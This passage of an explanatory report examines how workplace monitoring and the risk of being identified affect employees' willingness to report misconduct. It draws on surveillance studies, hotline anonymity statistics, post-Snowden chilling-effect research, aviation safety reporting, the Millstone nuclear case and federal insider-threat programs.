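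Purpose may still matter despite the German result. The study covered only 29 organizations, so it could have missed moderate differences between them, and its index counted kinds of monitoring without measuring how closely anyone used the data. Employees could answer "I don't know" about each kind, but the researchers counted only "yes" answers, so a system that employees had never heard of did not count as monitoring. This seriously limits how well the result applies to security software.

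### Access, notice, trust and participation

People's reactions to monitoring seem to depend on who can see the data. Wolff, Niessen and colleagues asked 886 people to react to descriptions of monitoring systems, according to *Article published* (2025), a notice from the German university FAU. Participants felt a greater invasion of privacy, worried more about evaluation and were less accepting when managers had access to the data. These were reactions to scenarios, but they suggest that an employer could help by letting a small security team read its logs and denying access to the managers who set pay and write appraisals.

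Monitoring more transparently and less invasively may also help. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found that organizations that did this could expect more positive attitudes. Tomczak and co-authors (2017) recommended telling employees about monitoring, restricting it to work-related behavior and using it for learning instead of deterrence.

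More positive attitudes do not necessarily lead to more reporting, though. Notice of monitoring could reassure an employee who had imagined that her employer read all her private messages, or alarm one who had not known that her employer recorded every file she opened. Whether notice encourages people to speak up probably depends on what the employer tells them, especially whether it explains what it will not do with the data.

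Trust in the employer may matter more than the details of a monitoring system. Brinson and Amini surveyed 633 people about keyboard and video monitoring. Those with greater privacy concerns showed more *reactance*, the urge to resist when one feels a loss of freedom. People with more reactance disliked monitoring more and were less satisfied with their jobs. But trust in the employer was more strongly linked to attitudes toward monitoring than reactance was, and people who trusted their employer tended to view monitoring favorably.

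The survey cannot show whether staff tolerate monitoring because they already trust their employer, or whether employers lose trust by monitoring staff badly. *The fragility of trust in digital workplace surveillance* cites a 2025 study by Flatøy and Lund-Tønnesen in which monitored employees could still believe that their managers trusted them, but monitoring affected whether they intended to leave. An employer with high trust scores could therefore fail to notice that monitoring is causing people to leave without raising concerns they may have.

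Fairness depends partly on whether the employer understands what the data mean. Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) argue in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers’ compliance* that workers' responses to surveillance depend on "decontextualization", the separation of data from the circumstances that explain them. They studied people who do paid tasks online, but the problem is general. A record that an engineer opened 40 old test certificates in one evening does not show whether she was checking for missing tests or collecting documents to sell. If she doubts that anyone will ask her before drawing a conclusion, she has a reason not to check for missing tests.

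Siegel, König and Jörg cite two laboratory studies, by Alge and by Douthitt and Aiello, in which monitoring had weaker negative effects when people had a say in how it was introduced or some control over it. Few employees have that much influence over real systems, which senior managers often choose. The German survey therefore asked employees whether their immediate supervisors invited their opinions and how much influence they thought their works council had. A works council represents employees inside a company, and German employers must involve it when they introduce monitoring.

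Neither supervisors who invited opinions nor influential works councils clearly reduced the link between monitoring and stress. Siegel, König and Jörg also reported that organizations with more influential councils used more monitoring, but the published coefficient of 1.05 is hard to believe. In the kind of model they used, it would mean that each extra point of influence multiplied the number of kinds of monitoring by about 2.9. Two extra points would multiply it by about eight, on an index that averages 5.7 and cannot exceed 15. If 1.05 is itself the multiplier, its interval of 0.84 to 1.33 includes 1, so there would be no clear link between council influence and monitoring.

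Employees in organizations with a works council rated monitoring as more controlling than employees elsewhere did, averaging 2.6 out of 5 compared with 2.1. Councils may tell employees about uses of data they would otherwise miss, or employees may be more likely to elect a council where managers are controlling. Either way, having a council does not automatically make employees comfortable with monitoring. A council could still help them speak up by giving them someone to tell outside their chain of command, but this study did not examine that.

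*Career opportunity of whistle-blower in the workplace* found that local government employees with a stronger emotional commitment to their organization were more likely to blow the whistle, and that this link was stronger among those who perceived more support from privacy legislation. This fits the idea that privacy makes reporting safer, but the study measured perceptions of the law, not monitoring by employers. Employees who know their legal rights may also differ in other ways from those who don't.

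### Can monitoring help people who report?

Monitoring can produce evidence that supports a report. If the valve company's testing machines record every test automatically, the engineer can point to a missing entry instead of asking managers to take her word against a colleague's. Miceli and Near found that observers are more likely to report when they have convincing evidence. In Mechtenberg and colleagues' experiment, prosecutors investigated fewer reports once many were unfounded. Records could also reduce this problem, because investigators who can check an allegation quickly have less reason to dismiss it.

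Records might also expose retaliation. If a company lays off an engineer soon after her report, dated drafts of the layoff list could show that a manager added her name the day after learning about the report. They could instead show that her name was already there three months earlier, which would clear the manager.

Under the decision rule, these benefits could outweigh the greater risk of identification. The engineer in the earlier example faces an expected cost of 6.4 under close monitoring and values a fix at 10, so she would report only if she thought a report had at least a 64% chance of working. Her original estimate was 30%. But suppose good records raised the chance of success to 50% and deterred managers enough to lower the chance of punishment from 0.3 to 0.2. Her expected benefit would be 5 and her expected cost would be 0.9 × 0.2 × 20 + 1 = 4.6, so she would report, though neither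 improvement would be enough by itself.

The evidence for this case is much weaker than the argument. The closest support comes from the interviews in *Digitalisation in Craft Enterprises*. Managers of craft businesses said that data from vehicle trackers, digital logs and time recording helped employees document their work and justify themselves to critical customers. More than half of the employees interviewed described stress from surveillance, and one spoke of becoming a "transparent employee". The managers may be right that records protect staff from unfair complaints, but those are disputes with customers, in which the employer and the employee are usually on the same side.

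An employee in a dispute with her employer may be unable to use the monitoring records, because the employer decides what to record, how long to keep it and who can read it. A manager who wants to punish her could search months of her activity for a minor violation, while she has no right to see when he changed her appraisal. If she copies the test records to protect herself, a security team could also see that as theft. Monitoring therefore helps employees who speak up most when someone independent of the accused managers can obtain the records and must preserve them once someone makes a report.

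Airlines routinely analyze flight data and also collect voluntary reports from crews, which suggests that such arrangements are possible. None of the workplace studies above tests whether employees report more when they know that records will back them up. A company could test this by guaranteeing employees at some sites that an independent investigator will preserve and examine the relevant logs, then comparing their reports with those from similar sites that receive the guarantee later.

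### Productivity tracking is not security logging

Most of the studies above concern monitoring of how much or how well people work. Siegel and colleagues' meta-analysis lists other reasons for monitoring, including protecting corporate secrets, avoiding legal liability and keeping employees safe. *The Technological Panopticon* (Hinde and Ophoff, 2020) discusses monitoring as a defense against insider threats and connects it with employees' sense that their privacy has been violated. Security monitoring could have a weaker or stronger effect on speaking up than productivity tracking does.

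A call-center worker may see her performance score every day and lose pay if it falls. An engineer whose employer logs file access may never notice the logging, and her records may go unread for years. Security logging should therefore cause less routine stress, and the small correlations from productivity studies may overstate its everyday effects. Logging cannot deter an employee who does not know about it, at least until a colleague gets into trouble.

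Security logs may be much more threatening than productivity monitoring to an employee who is considering reporting misconduct. Logs of files, messages, printing and building access might show what she knew, when she learned it and whom she told, while a typing score reveals little about whether she contacted a regulator. The likely consequence is also more serious than a poor performance rating, because a security investigation can end in dismissal or a lawsuit. Studies of productivity monitoring would miss most of this fear, since few of their participants had a secret that the monitoring could reveal.

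The usual advice for making monitoring acceptable is also harder to apply to security monitoring. Employers can use recordings of sales calls to coach staff, but they can't plausibly describe a search for leakers as coaching, since it is partly meant to deter. Employers can tell employees which systems they monitor and what they may do with the data, but if they published every rule that triggers an alert, a thief could avoid triggering one. They can also restrict the data to security staff, but those staff may be the people a potential whistleblower fears most.

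Employers can also use the same data for security and for tracking productivity. A company might install software to detect file theft and later use it to check when people start work. Employees who have seen this happen may not believe a promise that security staff will never use the logs to look for whistleblowers. To make such a promise believable, an employer would need to restrict access in a way that someone outside the security team can verify, for example by recording every search of an employee's data and having an independent auditor review those records.

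Monitoring has no average effect on performance, but security monitoring could still be justified if it prevented one theft of valuable designs, a benefit that a correlation based on routine performance would not detect. It could also stop an important report despite the small average effect on stress, because one frightened employee may be the only person who knows about a serious danger. Research on government surveillance and self-censorship may be a closer comparison than research on call centers, since it deals with people who fear what a record could later reveal about them.

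## Does being identifiable deter people from reporting?

Being identifiable probably deters some people from reporting, but the evidence is indirect. Many employees leave out their names when a channel lets them. After newspapers exposed US government surveillance in 2013, people also searched and read less about subjects that might look suspicious. Neither finding shows how many reports an employer loses when employees expect it to trace reports to them. Anonymity also has a drawback, because investigators confirm anonymous reports less often than named ones.

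### How an employer can trace a report

An employer can often work out who reported something without seeing the report. Suppose the regulator writes to the valve company about missing pressure tests and does not mention a source. The company can check its access logs to see who opened the test records in the preceding weeks. It can also check message *metadata* (records of who contacted whom and when) to see who wrote to a lawyer or the regulator, even if nobody reads the messages. If the letter includes facts that only a few people knew, the company can narrow down the possible sources without any software.

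The numbers below are invented.

| Clue | Employees who fit |
|---|---|
| Works at the company | 600 |
| Had access to the test records | 30 |
| Opened them in the month before the letter | 9 |
| Also visited the regulator's website from a company computer | 4 |

If the company gets the text of the report, it can compare the writing style with that of employees' emails. Suppose the four initially seem equally likely to have written the report, but the wording is ten times as likely to come from the engineer as from any of the others. The chance that she wrote it is then 10 ÷ (10 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 77%.

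That leaves a 23% chance that one of the other three wrote it, in which case the company would punish the wrong person. So even people who never intended to report anything have reason to fear the logs, and they are safest not opening the records.

### Anonymous and confidential reports

A report is *anonymous* if nobody who receives it knows who sent it, and *confidential* if a recipient knows the sender's name and promises to keep it from others. US rules do not always distinguish between the two. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the audit committees of company boards to set up procedures for the "confidential, anonymous submission" of employees' concerns about accounting. Federal sentencing guidelines mention reporting systems that allow "anonymity or confidentiality". National Law Review's *A high number of internal whistleblowers* quotes both texts.

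When an employee reports confidentially, investigators know who she is, so they can question her and watch for retaliation against her. But she has to trust the person who receives her report and everyone else who can open that person's files. An employee who reports anonymously needs to trust fewer people, but investigators cannot protect her if they do not know who she is.

As a compromise, many hotlines let reporters return to the system and answer questions without giving their names. The best figures on how often this happens come from NAVEX, which sells reporting systems and publishes yearly statistics from them. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organizations received in 2025. At the median organization, reporters returned at least once to 31% of anonymous reports. Investigators who had questions about the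 other 69% got no answer through the system.

Monitoring can undermine both arrangements. A hotline operator may never give the company the engineer's name, but the company's network records could show that she spent 20 minutes on the hotline's website on the evening the report arrived.

Many employees seem to doubt that they would stay anonymous. Personnel Today's *Majority of UK employees would report workplace malpractice* describes a survey of more than 2,000 UK employees by Safecall, a British hotline company. In the survey, 53% thought they would remain anonymous if they reported malpractice, and 38% expected consequences at work. 94% said they would report it, which is hard to believe given how many people who see wrongdoing say nothing.

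### Do anonymous channels bring in more reports?

Accounting researchers have found that protecting a reporter's identity can make people report more often, but it is not enough by itself. In the Amsterdam experiment involving a sensory-deprivation study, students could report the researcher anonymously, but only 9.4% did.

At the median organization in NAVEX's data, 55% of hotline reports were anonymous in 2025, and the share has stayed between 54% and 56% since 2022. Safecall (2026) reports that 56% of its own cases were anonymous. Both companies sell anonymous reporting, and their figures cover only organizations that use their systems.

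The 55% is a median across organizations, so a firm with ten reports counts as much as one with ten thousand, and larger organizations tend to receive a smaller share of their reports anonymously. NAVEX also publishes the anonymous share for each of 24 categories of report, across all its customers. Weighting those shares by the number of reports in each category gives an overall figure of about 28%. This means most reports across NAVEX's customers carry a name, even though the typical organization receives most of its reports anonymously.

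Neither percentage shows how many reports would disappear without anonymity. NAVEX's customers could lose anywhere from none of their reports, if every anonymous reporter would have given their name, to about 28%, if all of them would have kept quiet.

Differences between categories give some support to the idea that people withhold their names because they fear someone. Reporters withheld their names in 43% of cases about incivility at work and 41% of cases about harassment, compared with 8% of cases about data privacy. A person who reports a misdirected email may not be accusing anyone who could hurt her. Reports of retaliation seem to be an exception, at only 31%, but someone who describes what her manager did to her can hardly hide who she is.

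People who want to hide their names also choose different channels. At the median organization, 71% of web reports were anonymous, compared with 50% of telephone reports and 3% of reports made in other ways, mostly in person. No one can recognize a reporter's voice in a web report, but the report can leave a record on a company computer.

### What employers gain from more reports

The American professors Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch used NAVEX's records from more than 900 public companies to study what employers lose if identifiability suppresses reports. They summarized an early version of the work in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018).

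Companies that used their internal reporting systems more had fewer lawsuits later. A one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and 8.9% less money paid in settlements. Over three years, the differences grew to 6.9% and 20.4%. U4, an anti-corruption resource center, says that in the version of the study published in 2020, companies with more internal reports also had fewer and smaller government fines.

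Welch proposed the project, and NAVEX let the researchers see its data but did not pay them, according to Radical Compliance's *Holy Grail* (2018). The researchers never saw the substance of any complaint, so they could not judge how serious each one was.

The main difficulty is that well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. Stubben and Welch found that companies with weaker corporate governance used their reporting systems less, which suggests that the quality of management affects both reporting and lawsuits. They argue that if reports mainly reflected how much was going wrong, companies with more reports would have had more lawsuits, not fewer. This is a good reason not to treat a busy hotline as a bad sign, but it does not support Radical Compliance's advice to boards that more internal reporting is "always better", since a sudden rise in reports at one company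 could still mean more is going wrong there.

The results also do not isolate the effect of anonymity. They suggest that losing reports is costly, whatever the reason for the loss.

### Are anonymous reports believed?

Companies may be less likely to act on anonymous reports. *Study shows anonymous whistle-blowers less likely to be believed* (2010), a press release about research by Hunton and Rose, says that members of corporate audit committees often did nothing about an anonymous allegation of serious accounting breaches, but committed significant resources to investigating an identical one with a name attached. This result deserves little weight on its own because Bentley University concluded in 2014 that Hunton had fabricated the data behind two of his other papers, and journals have since retracted many more.

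NAVEX's records show the same pattern. At the median organization, investigators substantiated 34% of anonymous reports and 50% of named ones. These rates exclude cases that investigators closed for lack of information. The true gap is probably wider, because anonymous reports seem more likely to be closed for that reason.

Part of the gap could arise because people report different things anonymously than they do under their names. Investigators substantiate 74% of data-privacy reports, which usually carry a name, and 32% of discrimination reports, which are anonymous much more often. If anonymity made no difference within any of NAVEX's 24 categories, the mix of subjects alone would produce substantiation rates of 48.6% for anonymous reports and 53.3% for named ones. That gap is about five points, compared with 16 between the medians. The subject of the reports therefore probably explains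 less than half of the difference, although the two gaps are not strictly comparable because one pools all reports and the other compares organizations.

The rest could have several causes. Investigators may be unable to ask an anonymous reporter where to look, or may put less effort into a claim they distrust. Anonymous reports may also be weaker on average, since nobody can hold the sender responsible for a false one. "Substantiated" means that the employer accepted the report, whether or not it was true.

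NAVEX reports that organizations substantiate web reports more often than telephone reports (39% versus 33%), and concludes that the high share of anonymous web reports is no cause for concern. But the web figure includes named reports, so it doesn't show how often organizations substantiate anonymous ones.

Managers may not believe even a witness with direct knowledge. Stubben and Welch examined more than 2 million reports made between 2004 and 2017 and found that management was 47.7% more likely to substantiate secondhand reports than firsthand ones (*Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019). They suggest that people rarely pass on someone else's petty grievance. Experiments in *Not just hearsay and rumor* (Stubben, Burris and colleagues, 2024) indicate that managers suspect firsthand reporters of self-interest and assume that people pass along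 only legitimate concerns.

Under monitoring, secondhand reporting protects the colleague who reports more than the engineer who supplied the information. Even if the colleague had never opened the test records, the access logs would still list the engineer, and message records might show that she contacted the colleague the day before.

### Do people avoid information when a government is watching?

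In June 2013, newspapers published documents leaked by the contractor Edward Snowden about internet and telephone surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). People learned that they might be watched, but what they were allowed to do did not change, so researchers used the disclosures as a natural experiment.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker tracked Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries, according to their abstract on The Living Library. Independent raters had scored each term's sensitivity. Searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Penney, in *Chilling Effects* (2016), puts the fall at 5%.

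In Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker explains that users outside the United States also searched less for personal terms such as "eating disorder". The statistician Thomas Lumley (2014) questioned results like this, pointing out that other privacy-sensitive searches had fallen by a similar amount, so either something else had caused the change or people were worried about the NSA seeing their searches for pornography. The second explanation is possible, since people may want to hide embarrassing searches as well as suspicious ones, but it makes fear of punishment a less complete explanation.

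Penney lists further limits. The search data ended in December 2013, Google had rescaled them, and the study had no true control group. People might also have made the same searches on another search engine.

His own study used Wikipedia's traffic records, which give actual view counts. He took 48 articles that matched terrorism-related keywords from a Department of Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Together they drew 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. He fitted one trend line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after, then measured the jump between them.

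| Articles | Immediate change in views | Trend afterward |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 terrorism-related articles | Down more than 30% | Rising slightly |
| The same articles without "Hamas" | Down just under 25% | Falling by about 26,000 views a month |
| All of English Wikipedia | Down about 15% | Rising by about 114 million views a month |

Penney excluded the Wikipedia article on Hamas from his analysis because war in Gaza sharply increased its traffic in two of the months. The article drew 1.2 million views in July 2014, compared with an average of about 72,000 in ordinary months. He takes 15% as the general decline in Wikipedia's traffic and attributes the remaining decline of about 10 percentage points to surveillance.

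The immediate drop is better evidence than the long decline. Whether the later trend rose or fell depended on one article. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a mostly favorable review, notes that the traffic counts for the articles covered only desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. Penney's figures for Wikipedia as a whole covered every platform, so the shift to phones could have reduced the counted traffic to the terrorism articles while overall traffic grew. That shift is less likely to explain a sudden fall in a single month, but other news might. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, making the later drop look larger.

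Penney could not find a true control group either, because the news reached everyone at once. He used articles on security agencies and infrastructure as rough substitutes, since he expected people to read them without worrying. He also asked 415 people how likely they were to avoid each terrorism topic if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is below the midpoint, so most people probably did not expect to change what they read.

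Other researchers found weaker or shorter effects. Sören Preibusch studied Bing searches and use of the privacy browser Tor after the same disclosures, and concluded that changes in behavior "faded quickly". His data covered only nine months. Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert ran an experiment on the risk of embarrassing exposure online and found little sign of a chilling effect, though self-selection among participants may have biased the result.

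These studies concern what people look up or hide. Elizabeth Stoycheff's 2016 study of Facebook is closer to speaking up, because it examined willingness to voice a political opinion that others seem to reject. She concluded that knowing about government surveillance, and accepting it as necessary, affected how much this apparent disagreement discouraged people from speaking. But she measured what people said they would do, and disagreeing with friends about politics is different from accusing a manager.

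### What carries over to an employer who can dismiss people

The studies of searches and Wikipedia suggest that awareness of surveillance can change lawful behavior even when punishment is very unlikely, as it was for most readers of the encyclopedia's article on dirty bombs. An employee has more to fear, because her employer can identify her among a few dozen people and end her career at the company.

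The percentages themselves do not apply to employees. An employee who fears dismissal has more reason to be cautious than a Wikipedia reader, but she may also have much more reason to go ahead. Even slight unease can put off a curious reader, because he loses almost nothing by skipping an article. An engineer who believes that an untested valve will kill someone might speak up despite a fear that would stop a casual reader.

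The readers could also easily avoid observation by changing search engines or using a private browser. An employee can use her own phone to contact a regulator, but the test records are only on the company's system. If monitoring makes her avoid company channels, she may report to an outsider instead of her employer.

Preibusch's finding that the changes faded may not apply at work either. News about the NSA disappeared from the front pages, but an employee is reminded of surveillance when she gets a security warning at each login or sees a colleague dismissed after a leak investigation. But if years pass and nobody is harmed, she may stop thinking about the logs.

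The studies by Penney and by Marthews and Tucker measured whether people looked for information, not whether they spoke, so the closest parallel at work is the stage before a report. An employee who suspects a problem usually has to look for information too, by opening records or asking questions. If the engineer leaves the old test certificates alone because opening them would look suspicious, she may never have a definite concern to report. A survey of employees who observed a problem but didn't report it would not count her, and a more private hotline would not help her.

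## Can close monitoring and open reporting coexist?

Close monitoring and open reporting can coexist, at least in aviation. Recorders on many airliners track how crews fly, usually second by second, yet US airline and air-taxi pilots sent NASA 4,695 voluntary safety reports in February 2026. Nuclear plants also monitor staff closely while encouraging them to raise concerns, although the Millstone plant handled those concerns so badly in the 1990s that its regulator intervened. Federal insider-threat programs have rules to protect whistleblowers, but there is less evidence that they work.

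### How airlines monitor their pilots

Many airlines monitor data from ordinary flights to correct risky practices before they cause an accident. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, does not require this monitoring. The process works roughly as follows, according to the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), which the agency still lists as active guidance.

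1. Sensors send measurements such as airspeed and rate of descent to a recorder on the aircraft. Some recorders store more than 2,000 kinds of measurement, most of them once a second.
2. Staff collect the data every 3 to 20 days, or the aircraft transmits it wirelessly. It goes to an office that is usually part of the airline's flight safety department.
3. Software hides details that could identify the crew and looks for unusual events, such as a descent faster than 1,000 feet a minute on approach or a bank steeper than 45 degrees.
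4. A team from the airline and the pilots' union checks whether each event was real. A crew that deliberately switches to a parallel runway, for example, can appear to have drifted off course.
5. If the team needs an explanation, a *gatekeeper* can find out who was flying and contact them.

The pilots' union typically chooses a working captain as the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper can link a flight to its crew only for a limited time, and the airline needs the gatekeeper's agreement to follow up with an individual pilot. Airlines usually don't need names, because patterns across many flights reveal more about causes than a single flight does. If every type of aircraft descends too fast at one airport, the cause is more likely to be the approach to that airport than any one crew.

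The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), a federal rule, bars the agency from using data from a monitoring program it has approved to take action against the airline or its employees, except over criminal or deliberate acts. The rule does not limit what the airline itself may do with the data. Limits on discipline by the airline would most likely come from its agreement with the pilots' union, an agreement the FAA considers crucial to winning pilots' support for monitoring.

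Other employers could copy part of this arrangement. At the valve company, software might flag that someone had downloaded 40 test certificates in one evening but withhold the engineer's name. A gatekeeper whom employees trusted could then ask her about it before security staff learned who she was. But airline gatekeepers deal mainly with honest mistakes, whereas a security program must also deal with thieves, who would take the gatekeeper's call as a warning and destroy evidence. The program would therefore need exceptions for suspected theft, and employees would have to believe that it rarely used them.

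### Why airlines still need reports

Flight data shows what an aircraft did but often not why. In *Application of the Epidemiological Model in Studying Human Error in Aviation*, Cheaney and Billings quote a copilot whose aircraft was several thousand feet too high during a descent and came too close to another. The copilot had got up at 2:30 a.m. for a 5 a.m. departure and suspected that neither pilot had been as sharp as usual. A flight recorder would have captured the altitude but not the lack of sleep.

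Pilots' reports can help explain an event but are less reliable for measuring it. According to the FAA, even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the recorded distance. If an airline frightened its pilots into silence, it would still have the recorded data but would lose many of the explanations for it.

### How NASA protects people who report

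In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Its crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning everyone else, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In response, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) was created, which NASA has run since April 1976.

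Anyone in aviation can send ASRS a report. Reporters put their name and contact details on a separate strip so that NASA analysts can telephone them with questions. The analysts keep the strip only long enough to ask those questions, then stamp it with the date and return it as a receipt. They keep no copy and remove other identifying details from the report. In 1979 analysts wanted more information about roughly 16% of reports and reached about 70% of those reporters, according to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a law journal article (Eisenbraun, 1980). Follow-up is harder on corporate hotlines, because anonymous reporters often never return to answer questions.

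NASA must pass reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities, along with the reporter's identity. It has never breached the confidentiality of any other reporter, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021).

ASRS also tries to show people that reporting is worthwhile. Reynard, who directed ASRS when he wrote *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, explains there that most people would stop reporting if they saw no results. NASA therefore sent each reporter a letter of thanks and its latest safety newsletter. Some reports bring quick changes. Eisenbraun describes a pilot flying toward Las Vegas on a moonless night who followed a controller's instructions to descend to 3,500 feet, where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. His was the second report of this problem. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures there.

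### What the protection does not cover

The FAA may not use an ASRS report, or anything it learns from one, to punish people. But it can investigate a violation it discovers another way, for example from a witness. If it finds that the person broke a rule, it will waive the fine or license suspension only when four conditions are met.

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not show that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
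- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when he or she should have become aware of it.

A pilot named Booher lost an appeal because he did not meet the first condition. He had filed a report, but did not dispute a finding that his violation was deliberate, so the court upheld his license suspension, according to its opinion on Justia. The FAA had not used his report against him.

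The waiver covers only FAA penalties, so an airline could still discipline a pilot itself. Many airlines have separate Aviation Safety Action Programs, which protect employees from discipline when they report safety problems to their employer. The FAA's guidance on these programs, *AC 120-66C*, explains that much of the information they produce would otherwise be unobtainable. But the protection lasts only as long as the program does. Defense Daily's *Restore ASAPS, ASAP* reports that federal accident investigators were concerned when several major airlines, including American Airlines and US Airways, discontinued their programs.

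### What happened when protection changed

US aviation has changed its protections several times, which gives some idea of which ones matter.

| Program | Who received reports | Protection from FAA penalties | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-collision study, 1968–71 | FAA | Immunity, which the FAA revoked after about a year | Fell sharply, and the FAA abandoned the program |
| First safety reporting program, 1975–76 | FAA | Limited waiver for the reporter and others involved | Few or none |
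| ASRS, April 1976 to June 1979 | NASA | Limited waiver for everyone involved | About 17,000 |
| ASRS, from July 1979 | NASA | Waiver for the reporter only, with stricter conditions | About 8,000 in roughly the first year |

The fall in reports to the near-collision study supports the idea that people report less when they lose immunity. But Eisenbraun's account of the fall relies on testimony from people who wanted the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to keep offering immunity, and it includes no counts of reports.

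The change from the FAA to NASA is more informative, because the FAA had offered to waive penalties before it handed over the reporting program. A former ASRS director told the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) that the FAA's own program received no reports in its first six months. Eisenbraun cites testimony that reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over, which conflicts with the director's account if the FAA never received any. In either case, few pilots reported to the agency that could punish them, despite its promises.

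NASA's independence may not explain the whole increase. Before ASRS opened, the FAA also got the main aviation organizations to agree to recommend it to their members. In return, the FAA removed references to individual airlines and aircraft models from the database. According to the former director, a senior FAA official also insisted on strong immunity. Pilots may have started reporting because they trusted NASA, because their union told them to, or because the new promises were better.

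In March 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, proposed abolishing the waiver. Under the waiver, one person's report could protect everyone involved in an incident, even if others had seen the violation. Bond said that one airline had given its pilots blank report forms and told them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule. According to his figures, the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, but the waiver had blocked another 116. A congressional subcommittee chairman replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time whether a report existed.

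Under a compromise that took effect in July 1979, the waiver protected only the person who reported, and only if that person had no earlier violation. The FAA could also finish its investigation and record a violation, even if it imposed no penalty. At the same time, the agency wrote the ban on using reports for enforcement into its regulations.

Reporting did not collapse. ASRS had received about 17,000 reports by mid-1979, or just over 5,000 a year. Cheaney and Billings give a total of more than 25,000 after "four-plus years" of operation, so ASRS received about 8,000 more in little over a year. This suggests that people will accept some risk of a penalty as long as their own report cannot be used against them. Reynard similarly could imagine a reporting system succeeding without a waiver of penalties, but thought the ban on using reports against the people who submit them was essential.

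People could have become less candid without the number of reports falling, though. Once a colleague's report no longer protected the others involved in an incident, each of them had a reason to file their own. As Eisenbraun pointed out, ASRS could therefore receive as many reports about fewer incidents. People may also have become less willing to describe a colleague's mistake, because their report no longer shielded that colleague from a penalty.

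### Why a large number of reports can mislead

ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million since it began. General Aviation News' *More than 100,000 NASA reports expected to be filed in 2023* (2023) projected 52% more reports that year than in 2020, but 2020 is a poor baseline because the pandemic had grounded much of the world's air traffic.

Long-term growth in reports to NASA is also hard to interpret. Some of it may come from companies, which can now send NASA copies of reports that employees first made to them. Air traffic controllers' share of reports fell from 44.5% of roughly the first 14,000 to 3% of those NASA received in February 2026 (266 of 8,846). Controllers now have their own reporting program with separate protection, so this decline does not show that they have become afraid to speak.

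A fall in reports over a few months can be just as ambiguous. The *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) from ACSF, a safety foundation for charter airlines, shows that monthly reports to the foundation's program fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation suggests that winter weather had raised the earlier figures and that safety may have improved, but acknowledges that members may also have become less willing to report. As in the hospital units that Edmondson studied, the number of reports alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

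### Nuclear plants and the Millstone case

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires nuclear plant operators to check a worker's background, assess her psychologically and test her for drugs and alcohol before she can work unescorted in protected areas. Supervisors and coworkers must then watch for and report signs that she has become unreliable. Since 1996, the NRC has also expected operators to maintain a *safety-conscious work environment*, in which employees feel free to raise concerns and managers resolve them promptly. That expectation is a policy, not a binding rule, but separate regulations forbid retaliation and allow the NRC to fine operators for it.

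Close monitoring and open reporting can conflict. A plant engineer who keeps complaining about the same fault may strike her manager as obsessive or unstable. If he reports her behavior and she loses her access, she can no longer do her job, and the plant may describe this as a security measure. Whoever reviews the decision to remove her access therefore needs to know whether she had recently raised a concern.

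Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Connecticut, had this kind of screening in the 1990s and still became notorious for how it treated employees who raised concerns. George Galatis, an engineer there, had objected to how the plant handled used fuel, and *Time* put his story on its cover in March 1996. All three reactors had stopped operating by the end of that month. Later that year, an NRC review found that Millstone had not tolerated dissent for at least several years, and the NRC ordered the owner to hire an outside firm to oversee how it dealt with employees' concerns.

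The owner replaced senior managers, rebuilt its program for receiving concerns, and had executives check proposed discipline for signs of retaliation. One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but the third never did.

To judge whether the culture had improved, the owner and the outside firm relied heavily on surveys and interviews about employees' willingness to raise concerns. These were weak measures because employees knew that their jobs depended on a restart, which gave them a reason to answer encouragingly. Comparing the number of concerns before and after would not show whether the culture had improved either, since a new channel and an outside investigator can bring out old complaints as well as new ones.

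Even so, the Millstone case suggests that close screening need not prevent a workplace from becoming more open. Managers, complaint channels and oversight changed during the repair effort, but screening and behavioral observation continued throughout. If employees did become more willing to speak, they did so while still being monitored. However, the owner could not restart the reactors without satisfying the NRC, and few employers have such a strong incentive to listen.

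### Government insider-threat programs

In October 2011, after an army analyst gave WikiLeaks a large quantity of classified documents, President Obama ordered federal agencies that handle classified information to set up insider-threat programs. The order, Executive Order 13587, forbids these programs to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. Standards issued in 2012 require agencies to monitor what users do on classified networks. A separate directive that year bans officials from taking away someone's security clearance in retaliation for a protected disclosure.

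Agencies cannot easily follow the ban on detecting protected disclosures, because logs do not show why an analyst copied a file. The agency has to investigate to find out, and the investigation may reveal that she is a whistleblower. The ban would be easier to enforce if investigators had to stop and hand the case to an independent office as soon as they found signs of a protected disclosure.

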